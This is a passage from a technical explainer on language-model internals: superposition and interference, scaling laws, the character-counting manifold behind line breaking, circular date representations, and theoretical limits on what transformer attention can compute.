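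Elhage and colleagues suspected that the shapes were partly specific to their setup, and later work supports this. Shi and colleagues report that other training objectives produce larger shared blocks, and that correlated features can form clusters and rings. The general trade-off is more likely than the pentagons to carry over to large models. That trade-off would also explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things, though researchers dispute how common such neurons are.

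### What a later layer can read

Whether two overlapping features remain usable depends on how the next layer reads them. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two yes-or-no features, f₁ and f₂, share one dimension. Each feature is independently present with probability p, and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂.

A ReLU reader estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). It is wrong only when both features are present, because they cancel and h is zero. It explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 1%. The best linear reader explains exactly half, however rare the features are, because half of the variance in h always comes from the other feature.

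A linear probe can therefore do poorly even when a feature is present. MLP neurons, which are nonlinear, might also read that feature more clearly than attention heads, whose queries, keys and values are linear.

No later computation on a stored vector can recover information that the vector has lost. In the triangle arrangement, the three directions add up to zero, so a text with all three features at equal strength produces the same vector as a text with none of them. Interference should therefore cause errors on particular unusual combinations of features, even in a model that handles each feature well by itself.

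Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions, m, a model needs if one linear readout must work for every combination of up to k active features. To keep the sum of k overlaps between feature directions below an error ε, each overlap should be below about ε/k. Overlaps can't all be much smaller than 1/√m, so m must be at least about k²/ε². This argument assumes that the model writes and reads each feature along the same direction, but Garg and colleagues proved that nearly the same limit holds when the two directions differ.

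The number of available features matters much less, because the required width grows only with its logarithm. A more elaborate reader, which searches for the sparsest explanation of the whole vector, needs a width that grows with k instead of k². Adding a simple threshold to a linear reader doesn't reduce the required width by a comparable amount. This is consistent with the success of the ReLU above, because the ReLU reader may fail when both features are present, while Garg and colleagues' requirement covers every allowed combination.

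### Computing costs more than storing

A layer also has to produce new features. For example, it might combine "this text is in French" and "this text is a question" into "this is a French question", which is true only when both inputs are. Adler and Shavit studied networks that compute many such combinations at once, with both inputs and outputs in superposition.

The lower limit comes from counting the m′! ways to assign m′ combinations to m′ outputs. Specifying one assignment takes about m′ log m′ bits, which the weights must hold. A layer of n neurons with n inputs has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least about √(m′ log m′). By contrast, storing m′ features takes only about log m′ dimensions when few are active.

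Ignoring constant factors, storing a million yes-or-no features takes about 20 dimensions, while computing a million takes at least about 4,500 neurons. Adler and Shavit constructed a network that comes close to this minimum. Doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples both its number of weights and the number of features it can compute, which is a reason to expect a model's abilities to grow with its parameter count.

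The limit applies to a design that must be able to compute any assignment in the family. A network that computes one fixed set can be smaller. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes every pairwise combination of a fixed set of inputs with fewer neurons than the limit would allow.

It is less certain whether training finds such efficient solutions. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method would need 200 neurons, two per feature. When the features were sparse enough, the network shared neurons among them and computed useful approximations.

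In a later experiment, recounted by Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. In 2026 Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to a linear mixing term that the setup had accidentally added to the task, and the advantage vanished when they removed the term. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the clean task and found that the network handled only half of the features under squared error. When they penalized large errors more heavily, it learned to spread each feature over five to seven neurons. Training can therefore produce a simpler solution even when one that shares neurons among features exists, depending on how it measures error.

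### Why wider models predict better

As language models get larger, their loss falls along a smooth curve. The curve is close to a power law, in which each doubling of size removes the same fraction of the loss above some floor. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, traced part of this regularity to interference.

They used almost the same toy network as Elhage and colleagues but made some features more frequent than others. They used a training setting called weight decay to control how many features the network stored. When it stored only the most frequent features, the loss came from the ones it left out, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

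When the network stored all the features, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns. This is because each active feature disturbs the reading of another in proportion to their overlap, the loss is the square of that disturbance, and squared overlaps average about 1/m. The loss falls faster than 1/m when frequencies are very uneven. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, this happens once α exceeds about 1.5. For the tokens of ordinary text, α is close to 1.

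Liu and colleagues then tested four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its vector in the unembedding matrix as its direction. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. Doubling the width would cut that part by about 47%, compared with 50% under an exact 1/m law. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply a similar exponent of 0.88.

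The match is impressive for such a simple theory, but the unembedding matrix is only the last step of the model, and tokens are only a small part of what a model represents. Wider models in these families also tend to be deeper, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. A formula for average loss doesn't indicate which tasks a model will fail. Liu and colleagues note that two models with the same loss might differ in reasoning.

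Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, added terms for depth and training:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ measures the amount of training, m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the unpredictability of the text itself. When a given amount of computing power is divided optimally among training, width and depth, incomplete training accounts for half of the avoidable loss, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth. Halving the avoidable loss then takes 64 times as much computing power. If the formula is right, interference is a major source of error in a well-balanced model, but not the main one.

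The formula fits data from the Pythia and Chinchilla models, and a simplified version that combines width and depth fits a third family, Farseer. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance for these fits and found the Pythia evidence weaker for width and depth than for training time. The depth term is based on the assumption that most layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out. This seems unlike an induction circuit, where one layer depends on the output of another, but the two are compatible because a few such circuits could be essential for certain tasks while small corrections dominate the average loss.

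The more common explanation is that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data, because models learn frequent patterns first and rare ones later. Liu and Gore suggest that this may describe early training and that their own theory describes later training. If the data sets the exponent, training on text with different statistics should change it, whereas if interference sets it, the width exponent should stay near 1 and only the coefficient should change.

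*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) suggests that the 1/m rule holds only above a critical width. Guo, Liu and Gore trained toy networks on 10,000 equally frequent features, with about 50 of them active at a time. Below the critical width, the networks dropped some features entirely, even though all were equally useful, and extra width reduced the loss only slowly. Above it, they stored every feature and the loss fell as 1/m. The critical width grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. A model too narrow for its data might therefore lack some concepts altogether, while a wider one would have them all but read them with some noise.

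How best to divide parameters between width and depth is also unsettled. Liu and Gore's formula implies that both should grow as the cube root of the parameter count. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained models of 152 shapes and found that the best depth grew faster, as the 0.46 power of the parameter count. Their largest models had only 50 million parameters, and the formula describes large, well-trained models, so it may still hold at larger sizes.

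### From interference to mistakes

If overlaps cause errors, an attacker should be able to exploit them. A small change to the input could slightly activate many features whose interference pushes one reading in the same direction. Elhage and colleagues tested this on their toy networks with changes no larger than a tenth of the average input. As the networks began to use superposition, their vulnerability more than tripled and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

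Shi and colleagues review several later tests. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that none of 1,000 attacks on a small classifier succeeded once it had as many dimensions as classes. They also found that attacks on image models matched the pattern of overlaps more closely when the models had fewer dimensions. Other results on trained networks conflict. Gorton and Lewis reported signs that more robust image models use less superposition, while Bereska and colleagues found that training against attacks can increase the number of features a network uses. The two groups measured superposition in different ways, and neither could count a trained network's features directly. Interference can clearly cause errors, but it is still unknown how many of a language model's everyday mistakes it causes.

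Interference also makes it hard to work out a whole model's circuits from its weights, since a connection between two features may reflect their overlap instead of a useful computation. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) examines the connections that appear because of superposition. Olah and colleagues turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid this problem, because each graph needs to explain the model's behavior on only one text.

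## One task described both ways: counting characters to break a line

Circuits and geometry both help explain how a model starts a new line before the text gets too wide. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, does this. The paper starts from an attribution graph and ends with a description in terms of curves.

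Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width. A person can see how much room is left on a line, but a model receives only a list of tokens that aren't labeled with their lengths. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 with its space, so the model should start a new line first. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would bring the line to 46 and fit. The model has to count the characters so far, infer the limit from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it has not yet written.

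Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five, breaking only between words. By the third line, Haiku gave newlines a high probability in the right places at every width.

### From token lengths to a character count

A token's embedding already contains information about its length. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a running count.

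Each of these heads attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then shifts its attention to recent tokens, so the attention remaining on the newline roughly measures how many tokens the line has so far. One head stays on the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight. Since a token averages about four characters, this head's estimate of the character count is near 16 while it attends only to the newline and near 48 once its attention has left the newline. The head also adjusts the estimate when recent tokens are longer or shorter than average.

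Other heads shift their attention at different points in the line. Each first-layer head writes roughly along a straight line in the residual stream, but the sum of several heads' outputs forms a curve. Five first-layer heads account for 93% of the variation in the true count. Eleven heads from the first two layers account for 97%, because the second-layer heads refine the first layer's estimate.

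Gurnee and colleagues found that ten features in a dictionary of 10 million track the number of characters in the line. One is active when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count grows. Two or three features are usually active at once, and their relative strengths give a finer estimate than any one of them.

The researchers then averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. The averages form a twisting curve in those six dimensions, and the curve looks like a helix in the first three. Researchers call such a curve a manifold. The ten features lie along it, and blending neighboring features reproduces the points between them, with slight kinks near the features.

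### Why a curve works better than one dimension or 150

A model would have difficulty storing the character count along a single direction, with longer vectors for larger counts. Distinguishing 150 counts would require very long vectors, and the rescaling before each layer would remove most of the differences in length. Comparing the count with the line width would also be difficult. An attention score multiplies its two inputs, so for a count i and a line width k it would be proportional to i × k. This product rises steadily as the line fills up and has no peak near the limit.

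A circle solves the comparison problem. Place count i at the point (cos iα, sin iα), place width k at the angle kα, and let the head's QK matrix rotate the count forward by ε steps. The score is then

cos((k − i − ε)α)

which is largest when ε characters remain, whatever the width.

A curve that twists through about six dimensions keeps nearby counts similar while separating distant ones. A plain circle would put neighboring counts too close together. With 150 counts spaced evenly around it, neighbors would be 2.4 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would make the vector for 41 as different from the one for 42 as from the one for 140, and the model would use 150 dimensions for one number.

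This compromise has a side effect called ringing. As two counts move apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. To see why, imagine the counts on a circle, where each should ideally resemble only its close neighbors. Plotted against distance, that similarity is a narrow peak, which is a sum of many waves. Five dimensions have room only for a constant and the waves that complete one and two turns. If the peak is very narrow, the similarity at an angle θ becomes

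(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

This equals 1 at 0°, 0 at 72°, about −0.25 at 104° and 0.2 at 180°. The faster waves that would cancel these ripples don't fit in so few dimensions. Haiku's counts lie on an open curve, but Gurnee and colleagues found that waves of this kind captured at most 10% less of its variation than the best possible directions. Ringing is a form of interference, caused here by 150 counts sharing a few dimensions.

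### Detecting the limit and deciding

At each newline, the model stores the width of the line that just ended, on a second curve much like the first. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that compare the two curves, as in the circle example. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between the directions for count and width peaks when the two numbers are equal, but only at about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices transform these directions, the peak rises to about 1 and occurs at counts slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

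When the curves line up, the head attends to the newline, and its output indicates that the limit is near. Ringing produces some weaker matches, but softmax gives them little weight. The model uses sets of about three heads with different rotations, because a single head's output is similar whether 5 or 17 characters remain. The heads' outputs add up to a curve, mostly in two dimensions, that separates all the relevant distances.

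Late in the network, Haiku represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. On a chart with one quantity on each axis, the cases that need a newline all fall on one side of a diagonal, so a single linear test can find them. When the researchers fitted such a boundary to average vectors and applied it to real text, it ranked a place that needed a newline above one that didn't about 91% of the time. Some errors occurred because Haiku had predicted a different next word.

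The attribution graph represents the same decision as a combination of two features, one that promotes "aluminum" and one that is active near the line-length limit. Both feed a third feature that makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one limit, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

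### Removing the count, changing it and misleading it

If the curve holds the count that the model uses, removing it should damage line breaking and little else. Gurnee and colleagues set the count's subspace to zero in one early layer, and the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline.

They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example. At the last two tokens, in three neighboring early layers, they subtracted the average vector for the true count, 42, and added the average vector for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part altered whether the model broke the line. A similar swap later in the network, on the curve for remaining characters, had a similar effect. These swaps are stronger evidence than the ablation because they moved the prediction in the direction the proposed mechanism implies.

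Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to find a way to make the model fail. Some counting heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they attend to the marker "@@", after which a count may need to restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended partly to the marker, and the model no longer predicted the newline reliably. They compared this to a visual illusion in which a misleading cue changes how long a line looks. The marker also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter.

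They then tried 180 two-character insertions at the same positions. The newline's probability was originally 79%, and most insertions lowered it only moderately. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols or delimiters, such as ">>" and "||", and many of these also drew attention away from the previous newline. This correlation supports the explanation, though all 180 tests used variations of one prompt.

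### Similar curves in other models

Open models have similar curves, but not all of them can do the task. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which used text wrapped at 150 characters, Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of the newlines and Pythia-410m 63.8%. GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7%, though it is much larger than Pythia-410m. Size therefore can't explain the difference, and T-Tech suggests that the training data does. The count was also easiest to read at a later layer than in Haiku, from the third to the eighteenth depending on the model.

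In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found the same arrangement in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model for sentences with a set number of words and found three heads whose combined output grew as the end approached. They also gave it random strings of equal length, and it inferred the target length from the earlier strings. The queries for the current position and the keys for the target length lay on matching curves, with ringing. When the researchers replaced the lengths stored at the ends of the earlier strings, the model ended the next string at about the new length. Probes built from the heads' outputs also became active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, although this doesn't prove that the model needs the heads there.

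Models don't represent every ordered quantity with such a curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric size in three open models. They found one-dimensional curves when the quantity could be computed locally from the tokens, but more complicated or incoherent patterns when it required combining information across positions. This is puzzling because a character count also combines information from many positions.

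The curve may not be the whole explanation either. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a helix for character counts in Llama-3.1-8B, whose line breaks missed the target by 13.5 characters on average. They trained the model to bring the helix closer to an ideal shape, without training it on correct line breaks. The error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying only the improved helix into the original model reduced the error to 12.9, so the training must have changed something else that the model uses.

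### Days and months on circles

Researchers had found curved representations before the line-break study. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test for features that need more than one dimension. A feature qualifies if no rotation splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they can vary independently. Clustering sparse autoencoder features with similar directions revealed circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

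A circle seems ideal for questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Engels and colleagues moved the model's position on the circle to another day and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole vector. But GPT-2 has both circles and got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, so a model with a well-organized representation can't necessarily use it.

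A model may represent months in a circle and answer questions about them without using the circle to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The circular representation of the answer appeared only several layers after the sum. This fits the earlier intervention, which changed the starting day but didn't show how the model counted forward from it.

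Positions between two days on the circle may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that explicit clock times shifted the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day halfway toward its neighbor changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Sentences that were ambiguous between two days moved the vector toward the center of the circle rather than along its edge. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the weekdays behave like seven separate states. Character counts have many more values and may well behave differently.

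These shapes may come from the text itself. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them, and proved that this symmetry produces a circle in word embeddings. The circle can survive even if no sentence mentions two months, as long as a hidden variable such as the season also affects which other words appear with each month. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) argue more generally that cosine similarity can encode distance along a curve, which would explain why related values are close together.

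### What features and curves each add

Gurnee and colleagues needed the feature description to find the line-break mechanism. They had first tried probes and patching alone, but were looking for the wrong quantities. They had not separated the current character count from the line width, and didn't expect the model to store the width only at newlines. They discovered both facts from the attribution graph.

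The curve then made the mechanism easier to understand. The two descriptions are equivalent, apart from small reconstruction errors. The strengths of the ten features determine a position on the curve, and vice versa. But if there are also ten features for line width, describing a boundary head with features takes a table of 100 interactions, while describing it with curves takes only one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra burden of the feature description a "complexity tax".

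Researchers can find a curve only if they already know which quantity to look for and can vary it. This is easy for character counts but much harder for whatever leads the model to choose "aluminum", and Gurnee and colleagues described that only with features.

Gurnee and colleagues found similar count features in dictionaries of different sizes, which suggests that the ten pieces are not arbitrary. Describing a curve through separate features may add more complexity for other concepts. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found a messier pattern for concepts such as years, colors and temperature in Llama-3.1-8B. A few features could span the whole space around a curve, or each feature could cover one stretch of it. The sparse autoencoders they trained mixed the two and used far more features than the curve had dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues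 could recover some curves by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. They also found an unexpected curve for measurement uncertainty in scientific text this way, but they consider the method unreliable because many features respond to more than one concept.

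## The view that attention itself sets the limits

Circuits and curves describe what a particular model learned in training. The attention formula is the same in every transformer, so some researchers ask what it permits for any choice of weights. If they prove that no weights can make a task possible, no training data or method will help. The same kind of analysis explains an ability that is hard to match with designs that use less computation. These results all apply to a single pass, and a model that writes out intermediate steps can do more.

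### Looking up any earlier token

An attention head can find one token among a million with keys of only 20 numbers. Suppose each of 2²⁰ (about a million) positions has a different key of 20 entries, each +1 or −1. To look up a position, the head uses that position's key, multiplied by 4, as its query. The right key then scores 80, keys that differ from it in one entry score 72, and the rest score less. After softmax, the right token gets about 99.3% of the weight, so the head's output is almost exactly that token's value, however far back it is. Doubling the number of positions requires only one more entry in each key.

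This works because a transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory grows with the text. State-space models such as Mamba instead compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size, so they need much less computation to process long texts. But the fixed size limits how much they can copy. A state of s bits has 2ˢ possible values, and there are 26ᴸ strings of L letters. If there are more strings than values, at least two strings must leave the model in the same state. The model will then write the same thing after both, so it must copy at least one of them wrongly. To copy every string of 1,000 letters correctly, the state therefore needs at least 1,000 × log₂ 26 bits, or about 4,700.

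*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length grows exponentially with the model's width. The construction works like an induction head that matches the last few tokens instead of just one, so it can fail only when the same run of tokens occurs twice. The paper also found that pretrained transformers were far better than pretrained state-space models at copying and retrieving text from the prompt.

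The counting argument alone can't explain that result, because a state of a million 16-bit numbers could in principle hold 3.4 million random letters, far more than most prompts contain. A more likely reason is that a model with a fixed state must select what to store before the question arrives, whereas attention can search the whole text afterwards.

The difference matters for ordinary text too. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 language models, some using attention and others using gated convolutions, which mix information between positions with less computation. It traced 82% of the gap in prediction quality between the two kinds to cases where the model could have recalled the next word from earlier in the same text. An attention model with 70 million parameters did better on these cases than a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

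Designers have since built hybrids that keep a few attention layers. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers. It beat a comparable transformer on all 12 standard tests, while a model with no attention lagged at copying and at looking up numbers in a phone book. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* (2025) uses full attention in one layer out of four. Since a small amount of attention is enough to restore lookup, the ability probably comes from attention, as this view holds.

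### When every token matters

Some questions depend on every token in the input. One is parity, or whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, since flipping any bit changes the answer. Hahn (2020) argued in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that attention handles such questions badly because one token's influence shrinks as the input grows.

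Suppose all the attention scores in a model lie between −B and B. Then no token in a string of n tokens can get more than e²ᴮ/n of a head's weight. If one bit early in the string flips, the first attention layer changes the residual stream at every other position by at most a constant divided by n. The MLP layer that follows can enlarge this change only by a fixed factor if its weights are bounded. In the second attention layer, each position again gives the flipped bit a weight of order 1/n, and the other positions it averages over have changed by only about 1/n. So after any fixed number of layers, the residual stream at the last position, where the model gives its answer, has changed by at most C/n for some constant C.

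For a long string, the model therefore assigns "odd" almost the same probability before and after the flip. Since the flip changes the correct answer, the model can't be confident and right about both strings. As strings get longer, its loss approaches that of random guessing.

How much this limits a real model depends on B. If B is 2, a token in a string of 100,000 can get at most 0.055% of the weight. In the lookup example, however, scores reached 80, so the limit is e¹⁶⁰/n, which restricts nothing at any realistic length. The rescaling inside each layer can also magnify small differences. In 2022 Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity at any length, and used this rescaling to make its answers confident. So Hahn's argument doesn't rule out parity for all transformers, but it does show that averaging alone isn't enough. Concentrating on one token doesn't work either,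 because the head then ignores all the other bits the answer depends on.

### Transformers as shallow circuits

Researchers compare transformers with Boolean circuits to find limits that don't depend on the size of the scores. These circuits are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into a yes-or-no answer. A circuit with few layers resembles a transformer because both do a lot of work in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

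The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve in a fixed number of layers. A gate may take any number of inputs, but the number of gates can grow only as a power of the input length. Checking whether a string contains a 1 takes a single OR gate. Parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd, is not in AC0. A two-layer circuit has to list every string with an odd number of ones, which takes 524,288 AND gates for 20 bits. Extra layers reduce this number, but *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) cites the classic result that a circuit with h layers still needs at least 2^(c·N^(1/(h−1))) gates to compute the parity of N bits, for some constant c > 0. For any fixed h, that grows faster than any power of N.

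*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) describes a 2022 proof by Hao, Angluin and Frank that AC0 circuits can simulate simplified transformers in which each head attends to exactly one position. These transformers therefore can't compute parity, or even majority (whether most of the bits are ones).

Real attention heads can average over many positions, which makes majority easy. The matching circuit class is TC0, which adds threshold gates to AC0. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. Parity is in TC0 because a first layer of threshold gates can test whether the input has at least one 1, at least two, and so on. A second layer checks, for each odd number j, whether there are at least j ones but not j + 1, and an OR gate combines the results. For 1,000 bits, this takes about 1,500 gates.

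*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that transformers fall within TC0 if the number of bits in each internal value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Each layer consists of dot products, exponentials, sums and a division, and threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute all of these to the required precision. The model also has a fixed number of layers, so a circuit of fixed depth can compute the whole pass. The precision assumption is fairly realistic, because the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, and models commonly store numbers in 16 bits. Altabaa and colleagues note that if the precision doesn't grow at all, even transformers whose attention averages are within AC0.

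This ceiling is proved, but which problems lie above it is partly conjecture. One problem thought to lie above it is reachability, which asks whether a route connects two points in a network. If TC0 circuits could solve it, TC0 would equal NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The claim that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve reachability for networks of every size therefore depends on the two classes being different, which most researchers expect but nobody has proved.

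### How much information has to move

Other researchers measure how much information must travel between positions. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so it may struggle with questions about three tokens at once. In a task called Match3, the model must decide whether a number in the input sums to zero with any two others. Sanford and colleagues proved, without relying on any conjecture, that one layer can't do this unless it has many heads or very wide vectors (recounted in Alman and Yu, 2024, *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*).

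For deeper models, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky used Massively Parallel Computation (MPC), a theory that computer scientists developed to study data centers. In MPC, many machines each hold a small part of the input. In each round, a machine can do any computation on its own data and then exchange a limited number of messages with the others. A transformer's positions correspond to the machines, and its attention layers correspond to the rounds. Sanford and colleagues proved in 2024 that a transformer can simulate R rounds of MPC with a depth proportional to R, and that MPC can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's depth.

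They applied this to k-hop induction, which chains k of the lookups that an induction head performs. A model can double the number of hops at each step instead of using one layer per hop. Once every position has stored where one hop leads, each can retrieve what is stored at the position its hop leads to, which gives the result of two hops. Repeating this gives four hops, then eight, so 16 hops take four doublings, and the required depth grows with log k. The proof that no shallower model would work assumes a conjecture that, in MPC, telling one large cycle from two half-sized ones takes a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of their size.

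MPC allows unlimited computation within each machine, but the MLP layers at a position can do only a fixed amount. If a task is easy in MPC, the information can reach the position that needs it in time, but that position may still be unable to use it.

Information also flows in only one direction in a language model, from earlier tokens to later ones. Schnabel and colleagues (2025) built this into a theory called BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle). It splits the input in two at any point and measures how much information must pass from the first part to the second. The computation on the second part can use an *a*-bit summary of the first, made without access to the second, and *b* tokens that it selects from the first. A task is easy if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for every input length and every split.

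Parity is easy by this standard because the summary needs only one bit, which records whether the number of ones so far is odd. Looking up an item in a list is also easy, since the second part can select that item. Majority is hard because the summary must include a count, which needs more bits as the input grows. But a count for a million tokens needs only about 20 bits, and a residual stream with thousands of entries could surely carry that many. No theorem connects BAPO to transformers. Schnabel and colleagues proposed it as a model of a bottleneck they suspected in practice.

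### Programs that only count

AC0 and TC0 are upper bounds on what transformers can do, while C-RASP gives a lower bound. It is a small programming language whose programs translate directly into transformers, so for any task with a C-RASP program, there is a transformer that can do it. In C-RASP, information moves between positions only by counting how many positions so far have a given property. An attention head does this by giving every earlier position equal weight.

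Majority takes two counts and a comparison. Checking a string of round brackets is almost as simple. The program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position, marks any position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and accepts the string if there are no marks and the final counts are equal. Counting fails when round and square brackets are mixed, because "([)]" and "([])" contain the same brackets but only the second is correctly nested. C-RASP can check two kinds of bracket only if the nesting has a fixed maximum depth.

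C-RASP also can't do lookup, because its heads can't select positions by their content. Altabaa and colleagues proved that it can't perform even one-hop induction, the task of a single induction head. They also compared it with softmax attention on a family of lookup tasks with m-bit keys. A softmax head can solve these with a width proportional to m, as in the example of the million positions, while a C-RASP program needs a size of at least about 2ᵐ/m. This seems a serious flaw in a theory of language models, given how consistently training produces induction heads.

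Altabaa and colleagues compared these theories on a common set of tasks, and supplied new proofs where earlier work had left a prediction open.

| Task | AC0 | TC0 | C-RASP | MPC | BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Hard | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Parity | Hard | Easy | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Reading the item at a given position | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| One-hop induction | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy | Easy |
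| Adding two binary numbers | Easy | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| One kind of bracket, any depth | Hard | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Two kinds of bracket, any depth | Hard | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Reachability | Hard | Hard, if a conjecture holds | Hard, if a conjecture holds | Hard, if a conjecture holds | Hard |

The theories disagree on every task here except reachability, partly because "easy" means something different in each column. For TC0, it means only that the upper bound doesn't rule the task out, so the entry for binary addition is no reason to expect that models can add. For C-RASP, it means that someone can write down weights that solve the task. "Hard" varies too, since a task that C-RASP can't express may still be possible for a transformer that uses lookup. When Altabaa and colleagues tested the predictions on trained models, no theory matched all the results.

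All of these theories also concern inputs that grow without limit. At any fixed length, a large enough model could solve any of these tasks, if only by memorizing the answers. The proofs therefore don't show at what length a particular model will begin to fail.

### Fast attention after October 2026

Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of scores. A second group of theorems is about whether any faster method could produce the same output. Many of these theorems assumed a conjecture that turned out to be false, but the limits on what a single pass can compute did not depend on it.

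The conjecture is about satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, such as "x is true or y is false", and the task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that with three variables per clause, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, v. The strong version, SETH, was that for longer clauses no method does much better than trying all 2ᵛ assignments. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that disproved both. Lance Fortnow reported the results on October 28 in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

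SETH had supported the bounds on attention through a problem called orthogonal vectors. Given n lists of zeros and ones, each a few times log n long, the problem is to decide whether two of them never have a 1 in the same place. A construction from 2005 turns SAT into this problem. It splits the v variables into two halves and lists all 2^(v/2) assignments of each half. Each partial assignment gets a vector with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the assignment satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two partial assignments, one from each half, together satisfy every clause exactly when their vectors never share a 1. Each half has N = 2^(v/2) vectors, so a method that took N^1.9 steps would solve SAT in about 2^(0.95v) steps, which would contradict SETH.

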